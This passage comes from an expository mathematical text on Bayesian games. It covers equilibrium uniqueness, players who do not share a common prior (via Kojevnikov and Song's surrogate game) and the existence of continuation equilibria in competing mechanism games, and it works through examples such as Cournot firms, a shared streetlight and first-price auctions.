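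for every player, then best replies to two different strategy profiles are closer together than the profiles themselves, by at least a fixed factor. Banach's fixed-point theorem then gives exactly one equilibrium, and repeated best replies converge to it from any starting point. In the two-firm Cournot game, $\sigma_i = 2$ and $\tau_{ij} = 1$, so the distance at least halves each time, as in the earlier proof that the equilibrium is unique.

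In Su and Xu's example, three firms face a price that falls by $\beta$ per unit of total output, and firm $i$ has cost $\theta_i q_i + \tfrac{c}{2}q_i^2$ with $c>0$. Here $\sigma_i = 2\beta + c$ and the rivals' effects add up to $2\beta$, so the condition holds. With four firms, it would require $c > \beta$. But the condition is only sufficient, and the concave potential guarantees a pure equilibrium for any number of firms.

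For the equilibrium to be continuous, beliefs must also vary smoothly with type. They don't under the earlier Cournot prior whose density is $3/2$ when both costs lie on the same side of $1/2$, and $1/2$ otherwise. As a firm's cost rises past $1/2$, the firm suddenly expects its rival to have a higher cost and produce less, so its own output jumps up by 0.05 and the equilibrium is neither continuous nor monotone. Su and Xu show that the inequality above, which doesn't involve beliefs, still gives a unique equilibrium, though not necessarily a continuous one.

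In some games, a player's type also limits the available actions. For example, a firm with a high cost may be unable to finance a large output. According to Su and Xu, Tao and Xu proved in 2024 that, under moderate conditions, continuous equilibria exist when feasible actions depend on the player's own type and on the rivals' actions. If feasible actions depend only on the player's own type, the equilibrium is also unique under suitable monotonicity conditions.

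Uniqueness can fail when one player's action limits another's. Suppose the two Cournot firms ship their output through a pipeline that can carry only 1 unit in total. If firm 1 always ships 0.6 and firm 2 always ships 0.4, each would like to ship more, whatever its cost, but the pipeline is full. The same is true if each always ships 0.5, so both divisions are equilibria.

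## Players who do not share a prior

Nearly every theorem so far assumes a common prior, so players disagree only because they have observed different things. But two firms that rely on different market studies may disagree about how closely their costs are related, and each may know that the other disagrees. Kojevnikov and Song, whose theorem does not assume a common prior, note that critics such as Eddie Dekel and Faruk Gul find the assumption implausible, or even meaningless, as an account of what players believe.

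### Beliefs that fit no prior

Suppose two players' types are real numbers. Player 1 with type $t_1$ believes that $t_2$ is normally distributed with mean $r t_1$ and variance $\sigma_1^2$, and player 2 with type $t_2$ believes that $t_1$ is normally distributed with mean $r t_2$ and variance $\sigma_2^2$, where $r \neq 0$. The densities of these beliefs are $f(t_2 \mid t_1)$ and $g(t_1 \mid t_2)$.

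If the beliefs came from a common prior, each type would have a marginal density, $\phi_1$ or $\phi_2$, and we could write the joint density in two ways:

$$f(t_2 \mid t_1)\,\phi_1(t_1) = g(t_1 \mid t_2)\,\phi_2(t_2).$$

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$\log\phi_1(t_1) - \log\phi_2(t_2) = \log g(t_1 \mid t_2) - \log f(t_2 \mid t_1).$$

The left side is a function of $t_1$ minus a function of $t_2$. Differentiating it once with respect to each type therefore gives zero. On the right, only the terms containing the product $t_1t_2$ survive, which leaves

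$$0 = \frac{r}{\sigma_2^2} - \frac{r}{\sigma_1^2}.$$

So a common prior requires equal variances. If $r = 1/2$ and both variances are 1, the types are jointly normal under the common prior, with correlation $1/2$ and variance $4/3$ each. If player 2's variance is 4 instead, no common prior exists.

Kojevnikov and Song's own example has $r=1$ and adds a state that nobody observes. In the game above, the players could not share a prior when $r=1$, even with equal variances, because that prior would have to spread its probability evenly over the whole real line, which is impossible.

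The Milgrom–Weber condition, absolutely continuous information, is a property of a prior, so we cannot state it for these games. The beliefs still seem well behaved, since all of a player's types agree about which events have probability zero. They agree because every normal distribution has a positive density on the whole line.

### One product distribution for all beliefs

Kojevnikov and Song turn this agreement into a condition. Let $\eta_i(\cdot \mid t_i)$ be what type $t_i$ of player $i$ believes about the other players' types and the unobserved state, if there is one. The game satisfies absolute continuity of beliefs if there is a single product distribution $\nu = \nu_0 \times \nu_1 \times \cdots \times \nu_n$, with $\nu_0$ for the state, such that for every player $i$ and every type $t_i$,

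$$\eta_i(\cdot \mid t_i) \ \text{has a density with respect to}\ \nu_0 \times \nu_{-i}.$$

In other words, $\nu$ gives positive probability to every event that any type of any player thinks has positive probability. $\nu$ does not have to be any player's belief. In the normal example, $\nu$ can consist of independent standard normal distributions, whatever the variances.

With two players and no unobserved state, each player forms beliefs about only one type, so the product form adds no restriction. With three players, it rules out player 1 being certain that players 2 and 3 saw the same continuously distributed number, even if player 1 did not see that number.

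The condition also fails if uncountably many types of one player have beliefs that exclude one another, as in Hellman's game. It therefore fails when players share a continuous signal, even if they disagreed beforehand about how likely each signal was.

The condition holds if each player has at most countably many types, because we can choose $\nu_i$ to give every type of player $i$ positive probability and $\nu_0$ to be a mixture of all the types' beliefs about the state.

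### What the condition becomes under a common prior

When a common prior $p$ exists, the new condition is equivalent to the old one. Suppose $\nu$ satisfies the new condition and assigns probability zero to an event $N$. Then almost every type of player 1, as measured by $\nu_1$, assigns probability zero to the corresponding event. Every type of player 2 assigns probability zero to the remaining types of player 1, so the prior does too. Averaging over player 1's types gives $p(N)=0$, so $p$ has a density with respect to $\nu$, and hence with respect to the product of its own marginals.

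The converse needs a small correction, because a prior determines beliefs only for almost every type. Suppose the two players' types are independent and uniform on $[0,1]$. The Cantor set is uncountable but has probability zero, so the prior is compatible with player 1 being certain, at each type in the Cantor set, that player 2 has the same type. These beliefs violate absolute continuity of beliefs, even though the prior satisfies absolutely continuous information.

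Replacing these beliefs with uniform ones restores the condition without changing the prior. Kojevnikov and Song show that such a repair is always possible under a mild restriction on the type sets, which real-valued types satisfy.

### The surrogate game

Their existence proof replaces the original game with a surrogate game that has a common prior. To illustrate this with the streetlight game, suppose costs again lie between 0 and 2, but a neighbour with cost $c$ now believes that the other's cost follows a normal distribution centred on $c$, cut off at 0 and 2 and rescaled. The standard deviation is 1 for neighbour 1's belief and 2 for neighbour 2's. The rescaling factor depends only on the neighbour's own cost, so the cross-derivative argument still rules out a common prior.

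We first choose a distribution $\nu$ of costs, for instance independent and uniform on $[0,2]$. Let $f_i$ be the density of neighbour $i$'s beliefs with respect to $\nu$. If neighbour 1's cost is 0.6, then $f_1$ is about 1.24 when neighbour 2's cost is also 0.6, and about 0.46 when neighbour 2's cost is 2.

In the surrogate game, chance draws the costs from $\nu$, and neighbour $i$ receives the original payoff multiplied by $f_i$. For any number of players, with the state left out to keep the notation short,

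$$\int u_i(a,t)\,f_i(t)\,\nu_{-i}(dt_{-i}) = \int u_i(a,t)\,\eta_i(dt_{-i} \mid t_i).$$

Neighbour 1 now considers all of neighbour 2's costs equally likely, but neighbour 1's payoffs get more weight when neighbour 2's cost is close to its own. Each type therefore ranks its actions as before. The Milgrom–Weber proof also reweights payoffs in this way, but it gives every player's payoff the same weight, while here the weights differ between players.

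Types in the surrogate game are independent, so ordinary theorems apply. There are two actions, so Balder's theorem gives an equilibrium for any positive standard deviations. Kojevnikov and Song also find one directly when both standard deviations exceed $1/2$. In that case, when a neighbour's cost rises by a small amount, the probability that the other won't pay rises by a smaller amount, so the best reply to a cutoff is another cutoff. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem then gives a pair of cutoffs that are best replies to each other.

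When neighbour 1 uses a standard deviation of 1 and neighbour 2 uses 2, their cutoffs are about 0.59 and 0.70. If both used 1, they would share a cutoff of about 0.64, and if both used 2, about 0.66. Neighbour 1 pays less often because neighbour 1 expects the two costs to be more alike. With a cost of 0.6, neighbour 1 thinks there is a 41% chance that the other's cost is below 0.7, while neighbour 2 with the same cost would put that chance at 37%.

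### Correcting the neglected types

In an equilibrium of the surrogate game, every type plays optimally except possibly a set of types with probability zero under $\nu$. Suppose neighbour 1 follows the cutoff of 0.59 but never pays when the cost is a rational number. The rational numbers have probability zero under $\nu$, so this is still an equilibrium of the surrogate game. But at a cost of exactly 0.3, neighbour 1 could gain about 0.22 by paying.

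We correct this by letting each such type switch to a best reply. Every type of neighbour 2 gives the rational costs probability zero, so the switch does not change neighbour 2's expected payoff from any action. In a general game, we can correct all players' strategies at once. The types that play badly have probability zero under $\nu$, so by absolute continuity of beliefs, every type of every other player also gives them probability zero. Each best reply to the old strategies is therefore also a best reply to the corrected ones.

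The correction requires that every neglected type has a best reply. Kojevnikov and Song therefore assume that action sets are compact and that each payoff is upper semicontinuous in the player's own action. They also assume that the player's own type determines a finite bound on the payoff, $|u_i(a,t)| \le \bar u_i(t_i)$. Under these assumptions and absolute continuity of beliefs, they prove an equivalence:

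> The original game has a Bayesian equilibrium if and only if the surrogate game has an equilibrium for some admissible $\nu$.

"Admissible" means that $\nu$ satisfies the condition on beliefs and gives each bound $\bar u_i$ a finite average. Such a $\nu$ exists whenever the condition on beliefs holds, because we can reduce the weight on types with large bounds without reducing it to zero. For example, if the types are standard normal and the payoffs grow like $e^{t_i^2}$, the payoffs have an infinite average under the prior, so Balder's theorem does not apply directly. A $\nu$ with thinner tails gives them a finite average.

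### Continuous and discontinuous payoffs

If payoffs are continuous in actions for every type profile, so are the weighted payoffs. Balder's theorem then gives an equilibrium of the surrogate game, and the equivalence implies a Bayesian equilibrium of the original game. So when payoffs are continuous, dropping the common prior requires almost no further assumptions for an equilibrium to exist.

Dropping the common prior is harder when payoffs are discontinuous. Under a common prior, Carbonell-Nicolau and McLean require uniform payoff security and an upper semicontinuous sum of payoffs. That sum stays upper semicontinuous if all payoffs are multiplied by the same density, but it may not if players' different priors give them different densities.

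In this first-price auction, the auctioneer gives a tied painting to the bidder who values it more. If bidder 1 values it at 0.8, bidder 2 values it at 0.4, and both bid 0.30, their payoffs sum to 0.5, with no drop at the tie. If the weights for this pair of values are instead 1 for bidder 1 and 10 for bidder 2, the weighted sum is still 0.5 at the tie but close to 1 when bidder 2 bids slightly more, so the weighted sum drops at the tie.

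Kojevnikov and Song avoid the problem by requiring each player's payoff, rather than the sum of payoffs, to be upper semicontinuous in everyone's actions. Together with uniform payoff security and absolute continuity of beliefs, this condition guarantees a Bayesian equilibrium. The semicontinuity condition excludes first-price auctions for a single object under any tie-breaking rule, because two tied bidders who would both profit from winning cannot both win.

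Other games with jumps do qualify, such as one in which players contribute to a playground that the town builds if contributions reach a total of $K$. The town never refunds contributions. Payoffs jump up when the total reaches $K$, so they are upper semicontinuous. If the largest allowed contribution is at least what the playground is worth to any player, a player can contribute slightly more to ensure that the playground is still built when others give slightly less. An equilibrium then exists even if the players disagree about one another's values.

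The Cournot result also holds without a common prior. Kojevnikov and Song require each firm's cost, rather than total cost, to be lower semicontinuous, and describe this as stronger than Carbonell-Nicolau and McLean's condition. But each firm's cost depends only on its own output, so the two conditions coincide if we hold the other firms' outputs fixed. Firms with start-up costs can therefore have an equilibrium even if they disagree about the distribution of costs.

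### Why every type has to play optimally

Without a common prior, which types count as negligible depends on the $\nu$ that the analyst chooses. In the streetlight game, a uniform $\nu_1$ gives zero probability to a cost of exactly 0.3, so a mistake by a neighbour with that cost does not change the average payoff. A distribution that puts a tenth of its probability on 0.3 and spreads the rest uniformly also satisfies the condition on beliefs. Under this distribution, the same neighbour's mistake of 0.22 lowers the average payoff by 0.022.

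Kojevnikov and Song use this idea to characterise Bayesian equilibria. A strategy profile is optimal for every type if and only if it is an equilibrium of the surrogate game for every admissible $\nu$. If some type could gain by deviating, adding a little probability at that type would give a surrogate game where the player could gain on average. But if two admissible distributions assign probability zero to the same events, their surrogate games have the same equilibria.

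### Results that need no product distribution

Supermodular games, in which higher actions by others never weaken a player's incentive to raise their own, have equilibria without any condition on beliefs. Van Zandt (2010), in *Interim Bayesian Nash equilibrium on universal type spaces for supermodular games*, proves that these games have a greatest and a least equilibrium in which every type plays a best reply. The theorem places no restriction on type spaces, and a player's type includes their beliefs, so the players need not share a prior.

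Supermodularity helps because lower actions by others make lower actions more attractive. If everyone starts at their highest action and repeatedly switches to their greatest best reply, actions can only fall, so they converge at every type instead of oscillating like $s_n$. In the coordination game where both players see the same number and choose $L$ or $R$, the extreme equilibria are "always $L$" and "always $R$".

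In the streetlight game, by contrast, each neighbour gains less from paying if the other pays. With two neighbours, we can reverse the order of one neighbour's actions, so that "not paying" counts as the higher action. The game is then supermodular, so it has an equilibrium whatever the neighbours believe. The same reversal works for two Cournot firms with linear demand. It fails with three neighbours, because reversing the order for any one of them leaves two who still gain less from paying if the other pays. Kojevnikov and Song's theorem is more useful in that case.

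Suppose the neighbours both see a contractor's estimate $w$, drawn from a continuum, and disagree about the rest of each other's costs. The whole game violates absolute continuity of beliefs, but the game with $w$ fixed may satisfy it and so have an equilibrium. We can then use Levy's 2024 theorem on common-knowledge components, from *Bayesian equilibrium: from local to global*, to combine these equilibria into one for the whole game, if its regularity conditions hold. As Jacobovic and Solan note, the theorem does not require each component to be countable, as the earlier theorem of Hellman and Levy did. In this example, each component is uncountable when the private costs are continuous.

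Jacobovic and Solan, in their 2026 paper with Levy, also use density weights to extend their theorem on nested information to players with different priors $p_1,\dots,p_n$. They take the average $\bar p = (p_1+\cdots+p_n)/n$ as the common prior and multiply player $i$'s payoff by the density of $p_i$ with respect to $\bar p$. That density never exceeds $n$, so bounded payoffs stay bounded. The average need not be a product distribution, because the theorem assumes nested information instead of absolute continuity.

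When the model starts from players' priors rather than their beliefs, the theorem can leave the actions of some types unrestricted. Suppose player 2 thinks player 1's type may exceed 1, but player 1's own prior gives such types probability zero. Those types' weighted payoffs are then zero whatever they do, so the theorem allows them to choose any action, and player 2 has to take that action into account. This problem does not arise if the priors are mutually absolutely continuous, meaning that they give probability zero to exactly the same events.

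## Agents' messages after a principal changes its mechanism

In every game so far, the rules were in place before anyone chose an action, but in many markets competing firms choose the rules themselves. For example, two retailers may buy from the same suppliers, and each may decide how its orders and payments will depend on what the suppliers tell it about their costs. A player who designs and commits to such a rule is a principal, the rule is a mechanism, and the players who respond to it are agents.

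A competing mechanism game has two stages. In the first, the principals offer their mechanisms at the same time. In the second, the agents, who have private types, see all the offers, and each agent sends a message to every principal. The mechanisms then turn these messages into the principals' actions.

Once the principals have offered their mechanisms, the agents face a Bayesian game in which their actions are messages. A continuation equilibrium is an equilibrium of that game in which almost every type plays optimally. The usual solution concept for the whole game, perfect Bayesian equilibrium, requires a continuation equilibrium after every profile of mechanisms, including those that no principal offers in equilibrium. Otherwise a principal could not work out what it would earn by changing its mechanism. Existence must therefore be shown for a huge family of Bayesian games, one for each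 profile of mechanisms.

### Why asking for types is not enough

By the revelation principle, a single principal loses nothing by using a direct mechanism, which asks the agents only for their types. Suppose a retailer uses a complicated mechanism in which each type of supplier has an equilibrium message. The retailer could instead ask suppliers for their types and work out the messages itself. In equilibrium, no supplier gains by sending another type's message in the original mechanism, so none gains by lying about its type in the direct one. A direct mechanism is Bayesian incentive compatible if truth-telling is optimal for each agent when the others tell the truth.

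When there are several principals, agents also know what the others are offering. Peters, in *Competing Mechanisms*, gives an example from online shopping. A website offered a two-year warranty with a computer for \$77.99, but a buyer who left the warranty box unticked then saw a similar plan for \$56.99. Leaving the box unticked can reveal that the buyer knows of a cheaper warranty elsewhere, and this knowledge is unrelated to how much the buyer values a warranty.

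Such information can change the outcome even if agents have no private types. Peters illustrates the idea with a game in which principal 1 chooses Up or Down, principal 2 chooses Left or Right, and three agents only send messages. The table lists their payoffs.

| Actions | Principal 1 | Principal 2 | Each agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up and Left | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Up and Right | −1 | 3 | 0 |
| Down and Left | 3 | −1 | 0 |
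| Down and Right | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These agents have no private information to report, so a principal using a direct mechanism simply chooses an action. Down is better for principal 1 whatever principal 2 does, and Right is better for principal 2, so both earn 0.

Now suppose each principal commits to the action that most agents name. If both offer this mechanism, the agents name Up and Left. If principal 1 switches to always choosing Down, the agents name Right to principal 2, and principal 1 earns 0 instead of 3. All three agents send the same message, so no agent can change the result alone, and these messages form a continuation equilibrium. Neither principal gains by changing its mechanism, and both earn 2.

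Yamashita's *Recommendation Mechanisms and Mechanism Design with Multiple Principals, and Multiple Agents* gives an example with private types. Two retailers compete for components from two manufacturers, each of whom knows part of what consumers want. The finished product sells for 10, and each component costs 1 to make. If retailer 1 asks only about demand and pays 1 per component, retailer 2 can win both manufacturers by paying slightly more.

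But retailer 1 can also ask whether its rival has deviated. If both manufacturers say yes, retailer 1 orders nothing and pays each of them 10. The rival cannot profitably match these payments, because it would earn only 10 from the product. In equilibrium the rival makes no attractive offer, and retailer 1 earns 8.

A principal could ask agents to describe its rivals' mechanisms in full. But a rival's mechanism may depend on what agents report about the principal's own mechanism, which may depend on what they report about the rival's, and so on without end. In *A Revelation Principle for Competing Mechanisms* (1999), Epstein and Peters found a way to describe mechanisms that avoids this regress. Peters explains it with an example of two sellers. Seller 1 can offer mechanism $a$ or $b$, and seller 2 can offer $A$, $B$ or $C$. Suppose a buyer's best possible payoffs are as follows.

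| | $A$ | $B$ | $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 10 | 4 | 5 |
| $b$ | 6 | 10 | 8 |

To tell seller 1 what seller 2 is offering, the buyer first reports the highest payoff in the column, which is 10 for $A$ and $B$ and 8 for $C$. This doesn't distinguish $A$ from $B$. The payoff 8 is the highest in a column only when seller 1 offers $b$, so the buyer next reports the payoff in row $b$, which is 6 for $A$ and 10 for $B$. The two reports together identify seller 2's mechanism, and they don't depend on which mechanism seller 1 is using.

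Longer sequences of payoffs identify mechanisms in larger games. Epstein and Peters use this idea to construct a universal set of mechanisms, and any particular model's set of mechanisms fits into it. The revelation principle then holds again, but Peters considers the messages too complicated for practical use.

Yamashita (2010), in *Mechanism Games With Multiple Principals and Three or More Agents*, found a simpler language for agents' messages. As Attar, Campioni and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Keeping the Agents in the Dark*, each agent recommends a direct mechanism to each principal and reports a type. If all the agents, or all but one, recommend the same direct mechanism, the principal applies it to the reported types. Yamashita shows that with at least three agents, an outcome can arise in a pure equilibrium if and only if it is incentive compatible and gives each principal at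 least a certain threshold payoff.

### Naming the deviator

Balazs Szentes objected that these mechanisms force principals to give up all control over their actions. In a version of matching pennies, principal 1 and three agents each earn 1 if the principals play Up and Left or Down and Right, and $-1$ otherwise, while principal 2 earns the opposite. Principal 1 plays the action that most agents name. If mechanisms cannot randomise, the agents can work out which action principal 2's mechanism will produce and name the action that beats it. Principal 2 then earns $-1$ whatever mechanism it offers. It could do better if it chose its action itself.

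Seungjin Han therefore lets a principal send a message to itself at the same time as the agents send theirs. In *Robust Equilibria in General Competing Mechanism Games*, the agents also need to say less than in Yamashita's mechanism. Each agent tells principal $k$ its type and which principal, if any, has deviated. Let $\pi_k^*$ be the direct mechanism that principal $k$ normally uses, and $\pi_k^j$ the one that punishes principal $j$. If the agents report types $t$, a deviator-reporting mechanism chooses

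$$\begin{cases} \pi_k^j(t) & \text{if more than half of the agents name } j \neq k,\\ \pi_k^*(t) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Suppose there are three agents and principal 1 has deviated. If all three name principal 1 and one then switches, the other two still form a majority. If nobody has deviated, a single false accusation has no effect. With only two agents, either one could prevent the punishment by refusing to name the deviator.

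The agents must also be willing to report their types truthfully. Han requires $\pi_k^*$ and $\pi_k^j$ to be incentive compatible, and assumes that an agent's payoff is a sum with one term for each principal:

$$u_i(a,t) = \sum_k u_{ik}(a_k,t).$$

The message an agent sends to one principal then has no effect on what it wants from another. It is optimal for the agents to name the deviator and report their types truthfully to the other principals, whatever happens between the agents and the deviator. Only their messages to the deviator remain to be determined.

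### The game that follows a deviation

Let principal 1 deviate to a mechanism $g$. Agent $i$ sends it a message $m_i$, and principal 1 sends itself a message $m_0$. The mechanism turns the whole list $m$ into an action $g(m)$, which may be random. The other principals respond to truthful reports with the actions $\pi(t)$. For the messages to principal 1, the payoffs that matter are

$$\underbrace{u_{i1}(g(m),t)}_{\text{agent } i} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \underbrace{v_1(g(m),\pi(t),t)}_{\text{principal } 1},$$

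or their expected values if actions are random. This is a Bayesian game with messages as actions, so the existence theorems for such games may apply. The footnote mentioned earlier, in which Han relies on uniformly continuous payoffs and absolutely continuous information, is about this game. The Milgrom–Weber theorem needs randomised messages, which Han allows and Yamashita's 2010 model does not.

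The footnote is correct, but the definition of a competing mechanism game doesn't guarantee either condition. The easiest requirement to check is that the action sets, here the message sets, are compact. They are, because Han assumes that every set in the model is a compact metric space. A mechanism that accepted any real number as a message would violate this requirement.

Continuity in messages is more of a problem. If the original payoffs are continuous in the principals' actions and $g$ is continuous, then the payoff $u_{i1}(g(m),t)$ is continuous in messages, but a mechanism only has to be measurable. For example, a retailer might place an order if a supplier reports a cost of at most $1/2$, and otherwise order nothing. In a first-price auction, the messages are bids, and the outcome jumps at a tie. If $g$ produces random actions, expected payoffs vary continuously with messages as long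 as $g(m)$ does so in the sense of weak convergence.

The payoff of principal 1 also depends on types through $\pi$, which again only has to be measurable. Suppose retailer 2's punishment is to buy one unit for $1/2$ if supplier 1 reports a cost of at most $1/2$, and to resell it. Supplier 1 has no reason to lie. Retailer 1 sells $m_0$ units from its own stock, with $m_0$ between 0 and 1, at a market price of 2 minus total sales. Its payoff is

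$$m_0\,\big(2 - m_0 - \pi(t)\big),$$

where $\pi(t)$ is 1 if supplier 1's cost is at most $1/2$ and 0 otherwise.

This payoff jumps as supplier 1's cost crosses $1/2$, so it is not uniformly continuous in messages and types together. But for each cost, it is a smooth function of $m_0$, with a slope between $-1$ and $2$. As in the Cournot game with a subsidy, continuity in actions is enough for the existence theorem. If the cost is uniform on $[0,1]$, retailer 1 does best by selling $3/4$ of a unit.

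The information condition concerns the joint distribution of the agents' types, which Han leaves unrestricted. Under some distributions, the agents have no equilibrium. Suppose two agents each send $U$ or $D$, and principal 1 has four possible actions, one for each pair of letters. Let $g$ assign each pair its action. If the agents' types and payoffs are those of Hellman's game, the message game is Hellman's game, which has no equilibrium in measurable strategies. (Adding types with probability zero can make the type sets compact.) Each agent has only two messages, so the lack of an equilibrium isn't due to a failure of continuity.

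The deviating principal is also a player in the message game. It has no private information, so we can treat it as having a single type with probability one. Adding it does not change the density of the prior, so the game satisfies absolute continuity of information if the agents' types do. The principal's payoff still depends on the agents' types, which the theorem allows.

The footnote covers the case in which one principal deviates. Perfect Bayesian equilibrium also requires continuation equilibria after several principals have deviated. If principal 2 deviates too, its mechanism $g_2$ enters principal 1's payoff, so $g_2$ must be continuous in messages as well.

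### A mechanism with no best message

Suppose principal 1 can pay agent 1 any amount from 0 to 1, and agent 1 cares only about money. Principal 1 offers a mechanism that accepts any message $m$ in $[0,1]$ and pays

$$g(m) = \begin{cases} m & \text{if } m < 1,\\ 0 & \text{if } m = 1.\end{cases}$$

The message set is compact, $g$ is measurable, and the agent's payoff is continuous in the payment. We can take all types to be independent, which makes information absolutely continuous. But the payment drops to 0 at the message 1, so the agent has no best message, as in the one-player example in the first section.

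The agent has no optimal random message either. The payment is always below 1, so an agent who randomises earns $1-\delta$ on average for some $\delta > 0$, and could earn $1-\delta/2$ by sending that number instead. So no continuation equilibrium exists after this offer, whatever the other principals offer.

If this mechanism is available, the whole game has no perfect Bayesian equilibrium under Han's definition, because that definition requires a continuation equilibrium after every profile of available mechanisms. This is true however well behaved the equilibrium offers would have been, and even if no principal would want to pay agent 1 in this way.

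In this example the agent can at least get within any positive tolerance of the best possible payoff. With two agents, even approximate equilibria can fail to exist. Suppose each agent names a number in $[0,1]$, and the principal pays 1 to the agent with the larger number, counting 1 as 0 and tossing a coin to break ties. Whatever strategy one agent uses, the other can win with probability as close to 1 as it likes by naming a number close enough to 1. In an approximate equilibrium with tolerance $\varepsilon$, each agent must therefore earn at least $1-\varepsilon$. But their payoffs sum to 1, so no approximate equilibrium exists when $\varepsilon < 1/2$.

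### Would a principal offer such a mechanism?

In the same footnote, Han answers that a continuation equilibrium should exist naturally, because a deviating principal will certainly choose a mechanism that has one. This is plausible in both examples. In the first, the principal could pay agent 1 a fixed amount of 1, and in the second, the principal could toss a coin to decide which agent gets the money. Each principal would get almost exactly what it could have expected from the troublesome mechanism.

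A more general argument also supports the reply. Suppose information is absolutely continuous, payoffs are bounded and continuous in the principals' actions, and $g$ has approximate continuation equilibria with tolerances that shrink to zero. Each equilibrium gives a direct mechanism, which assigns to every type profile the lottery over actions that the agents' messages would produce. Some subsequence of these direct mechanisms converges weakly, by the same compactness argument as for behavioural strategies.

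Because the prior has a density, the expected payoffs from truthful reports and from lies converge too. After a correction for reports with probability zero, the limit is therefore an incentive-compatible direct mechanism. It gives principal 1 the limit of its payoffs under $g$.

However, this argument covers only the mechanisms that principals will choose, while the definition of equilibrium applies to every mechanism they could choose. Using the argument therefore requires changing the definition or removing some mechanisms from the game. Removing them is not straightforward, because whether a mechanism has a continuation equilibrium can depend on what the other principals offer.

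Suppose principal 1 uses the function $g$ above to turn its own message $m_0$ into an action, and its payoff is this action multiplied by principal 2's action. If principal 2 always chooses $-1$, principal 1's best message is 0 and a continuation equilibrium exists, but if principal 2 always chooses $1$, principal 1 has no best message, so none exists. If we allowed this mechanism only when it has a continuation equilibrium, the offers available to principal 1 would depend on principal 2's offer. If we excluded it entirely, principal 1 couldn't use it even when a continuation equilibrium exists.

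In the earlier working paper, Yamashita writes that it isn't obvious whether the agents have an equilibrium response to every profile of contracts, and assumes that they do. This assumption also restricts the set of contracts, because the paper considers only pure strategies, and the agents may have no pure equilibrium even with two messages each. For example, if a principal pays agent 1 when two agents' messages match and agent 2 when they differ, the agents play matching pennies.

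### Restricting the mechanisms

One solution is to allow only continuous mechanisms with compact message sets. Balder's theorem then guarantees a continuation equilibrium after every profile of offers, provided that the original payoffs are bounded and continuous in actions and the agents' types satisfy absolute continuity.

This restriction does not always make a principal worse off. In the earlier example, the retailer pays $1/2$ for a unit if the supplier reports a cost of at most $1/2$. With a continuous mechanism, the retailer could buy for certain if the report is at most 0.49, never buy if it is at least 0.51, and buy with a steadily falling probability in between. A supplier with a cost below $1/2$ wants to sell, so it reports 0.49 or less, while a supplier with a higher cost reports 0.51 or more. The outcome is the same as before, although suppliers with costs close to $1/2$ no longer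 report them exactly.

Requiring continuous mechanisms excludes first-price auctions. It can also exclude the direct mechanisms that punish a deviator, because their outcomes can jump as the reported types change. If agents' payoffs are separable across principals, we can keep these direct mechanisms by letting each principal offer either a continuous mechanism or one in which honest reporting is an equilibrium. Agents then report honestly to the principals who offer the second kind, and Balder's theorem shows that an equilibrium exists for the messages to the other principals.

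Attar and colleagues begin with finite sets of types, messages and decisions. The agents then always play a finite game, so Harsanyi's theorem gives a continuation equilibrium without a continuity condition. In their model, a principal can also send private signals that tell each agent something about how its mechanism works. For instance, an auctioneer might disclose the reserve price to some bidders but not others. These signals become part of the agents' types in the message game, so the signal sets must also be finite.

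If signals could come from a continuum, a principal could violate absolute continuity by sending two agents the same random number. It could also recreate Hellman's game by drawing the agents' signals from that game's distribution of types and setting each agent's probability of payment equal to the agent's payoff in that game. The agents would then have no equilibrium, even if each had only two messages and no private information of its own.

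Finite message sets are too small for agents to describe rival mechanisms exactly, because even a mechanism with two messages and two possible decisions can use a continuum of probabilities. For their own revelation principle, Attar and colleagues therefore let signals and messages be any numbers in $[0,1]$ and require only that decision rules be measurable. The counterexample then applies again. If an agent prefers one decision to another whatever else happens, a principal can make the preferred decision with probability $m$ after a message $m$ below 1, and make the other after the message 1, so the agent has no best message.

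The revelation principle of Attar and colleagues converts any perfect Bayesian equilibrium of this larger game into one with truthful reports. But if every measurable mechanism is available and some agent has such a preference, the larger game has no perfect Bayesian equilibrium to convert. Attar and colleagues note that one of their earlier results extends to infinitely many messages only if an equilibrium still exists.

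The most direct solution is to restrict principals to incentive-compatible direct mechanisms. Truth-telling is then a continuation equilibrium by construction, even if the mechanisms are discontinuous and information is not absolutely continuous. If agents' payoffs are separable, Han shows that a profile of direct mechanisms is incentive compatible if and only if each mechanism is incentive compatible on its own. The set of mechanisms available to each principal therefore does not depend on what the others offer.

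But with these mechanisms, agents cannot report a deviation. In the game with the majority vote, the principals would go back to choosing Down and Right and earning 0.

If payoffs are not separable, truth-telling is no longer guaranteed. *Interacting Principal-Agent Games* (2026) points out that a small change in one principal's mechanism can alter which mechanisms are incentive compatible for the others. For example, suppose a buyer wants only one bicycle, and seller 1 sells one for $1/2$ to any buyer who reports a value of at least $1/2$. This is incentive compatible if seller 1 is the only seller. If seller 2 starts giving bicycles away, a buyer with a value of 0.8 who still tells seller 1 the truth pays $1/2$ for a second, useless bicycle. The buyer would rather report a value below $1/2$, so seller 1's unchanged mechanism is no longer incentive compatible.

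## Principals who choose mechanisms against each other

Restricting principals to incentive-compatible direct mechanisms determines how the agents behave, but the principals still have to choose their mechanisms. For example, how much a retailer should buy from a supplier who reports a low cost depends on how much a rival retailer will buy after the same report. The principals therefore play their own game, in which strategies are functions of the reported types, and an equilibrium must exist in that game too.

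### Han's existence argument

Let $\pi_k(\cdot \mid t)$ be the lottery over actions that principal $k$'s mechanism produces when the agents report $t$. If there are $K$ principals and the agents are honest, principal $k$ expects to earn

$$V_k(\pi) = \int_T \int_A v_k(a,t)\, \pi_1(da_1 \mid t) \cdots \pi_K(da_K \mid t)\, p(dt).$$

The 2023 version of *Robust Equilibria in General Competing Mechanism Games* argues that this game has an equilibrium. Agents' payoffs are again separable across principals, so each principal's set of incentive-compatible mechanisms does not depend on what the others offer. Each set is nonempty, convex and compact, and $V_k$ is linear in $\pi_k$, so Glicksberg's theorem applies.

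Most of this is easy to confirm. A mechanism that ignores the reports is incentive compatible, so the set is nonempty. If an agent faces a mixture of two incentive-compatible mechanisms, the payoff from each report is the same mixture of its payoffs under the two mechanisms, so honesty is still optimal and the set is convex. The payoff is linear in $\pi_k$ because $\pi_k$ appears only once in the integral.

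The proof does not establish that the set of incentive-compatible mechanisms is compact. It measures the distance between mechanisms with an $L^p$ norm, which is the $p$-th root of the average $p$-th power of the gap between them. It then assumes, without proof, that a sequence of incentive-compatible mechanisms has a limit point.

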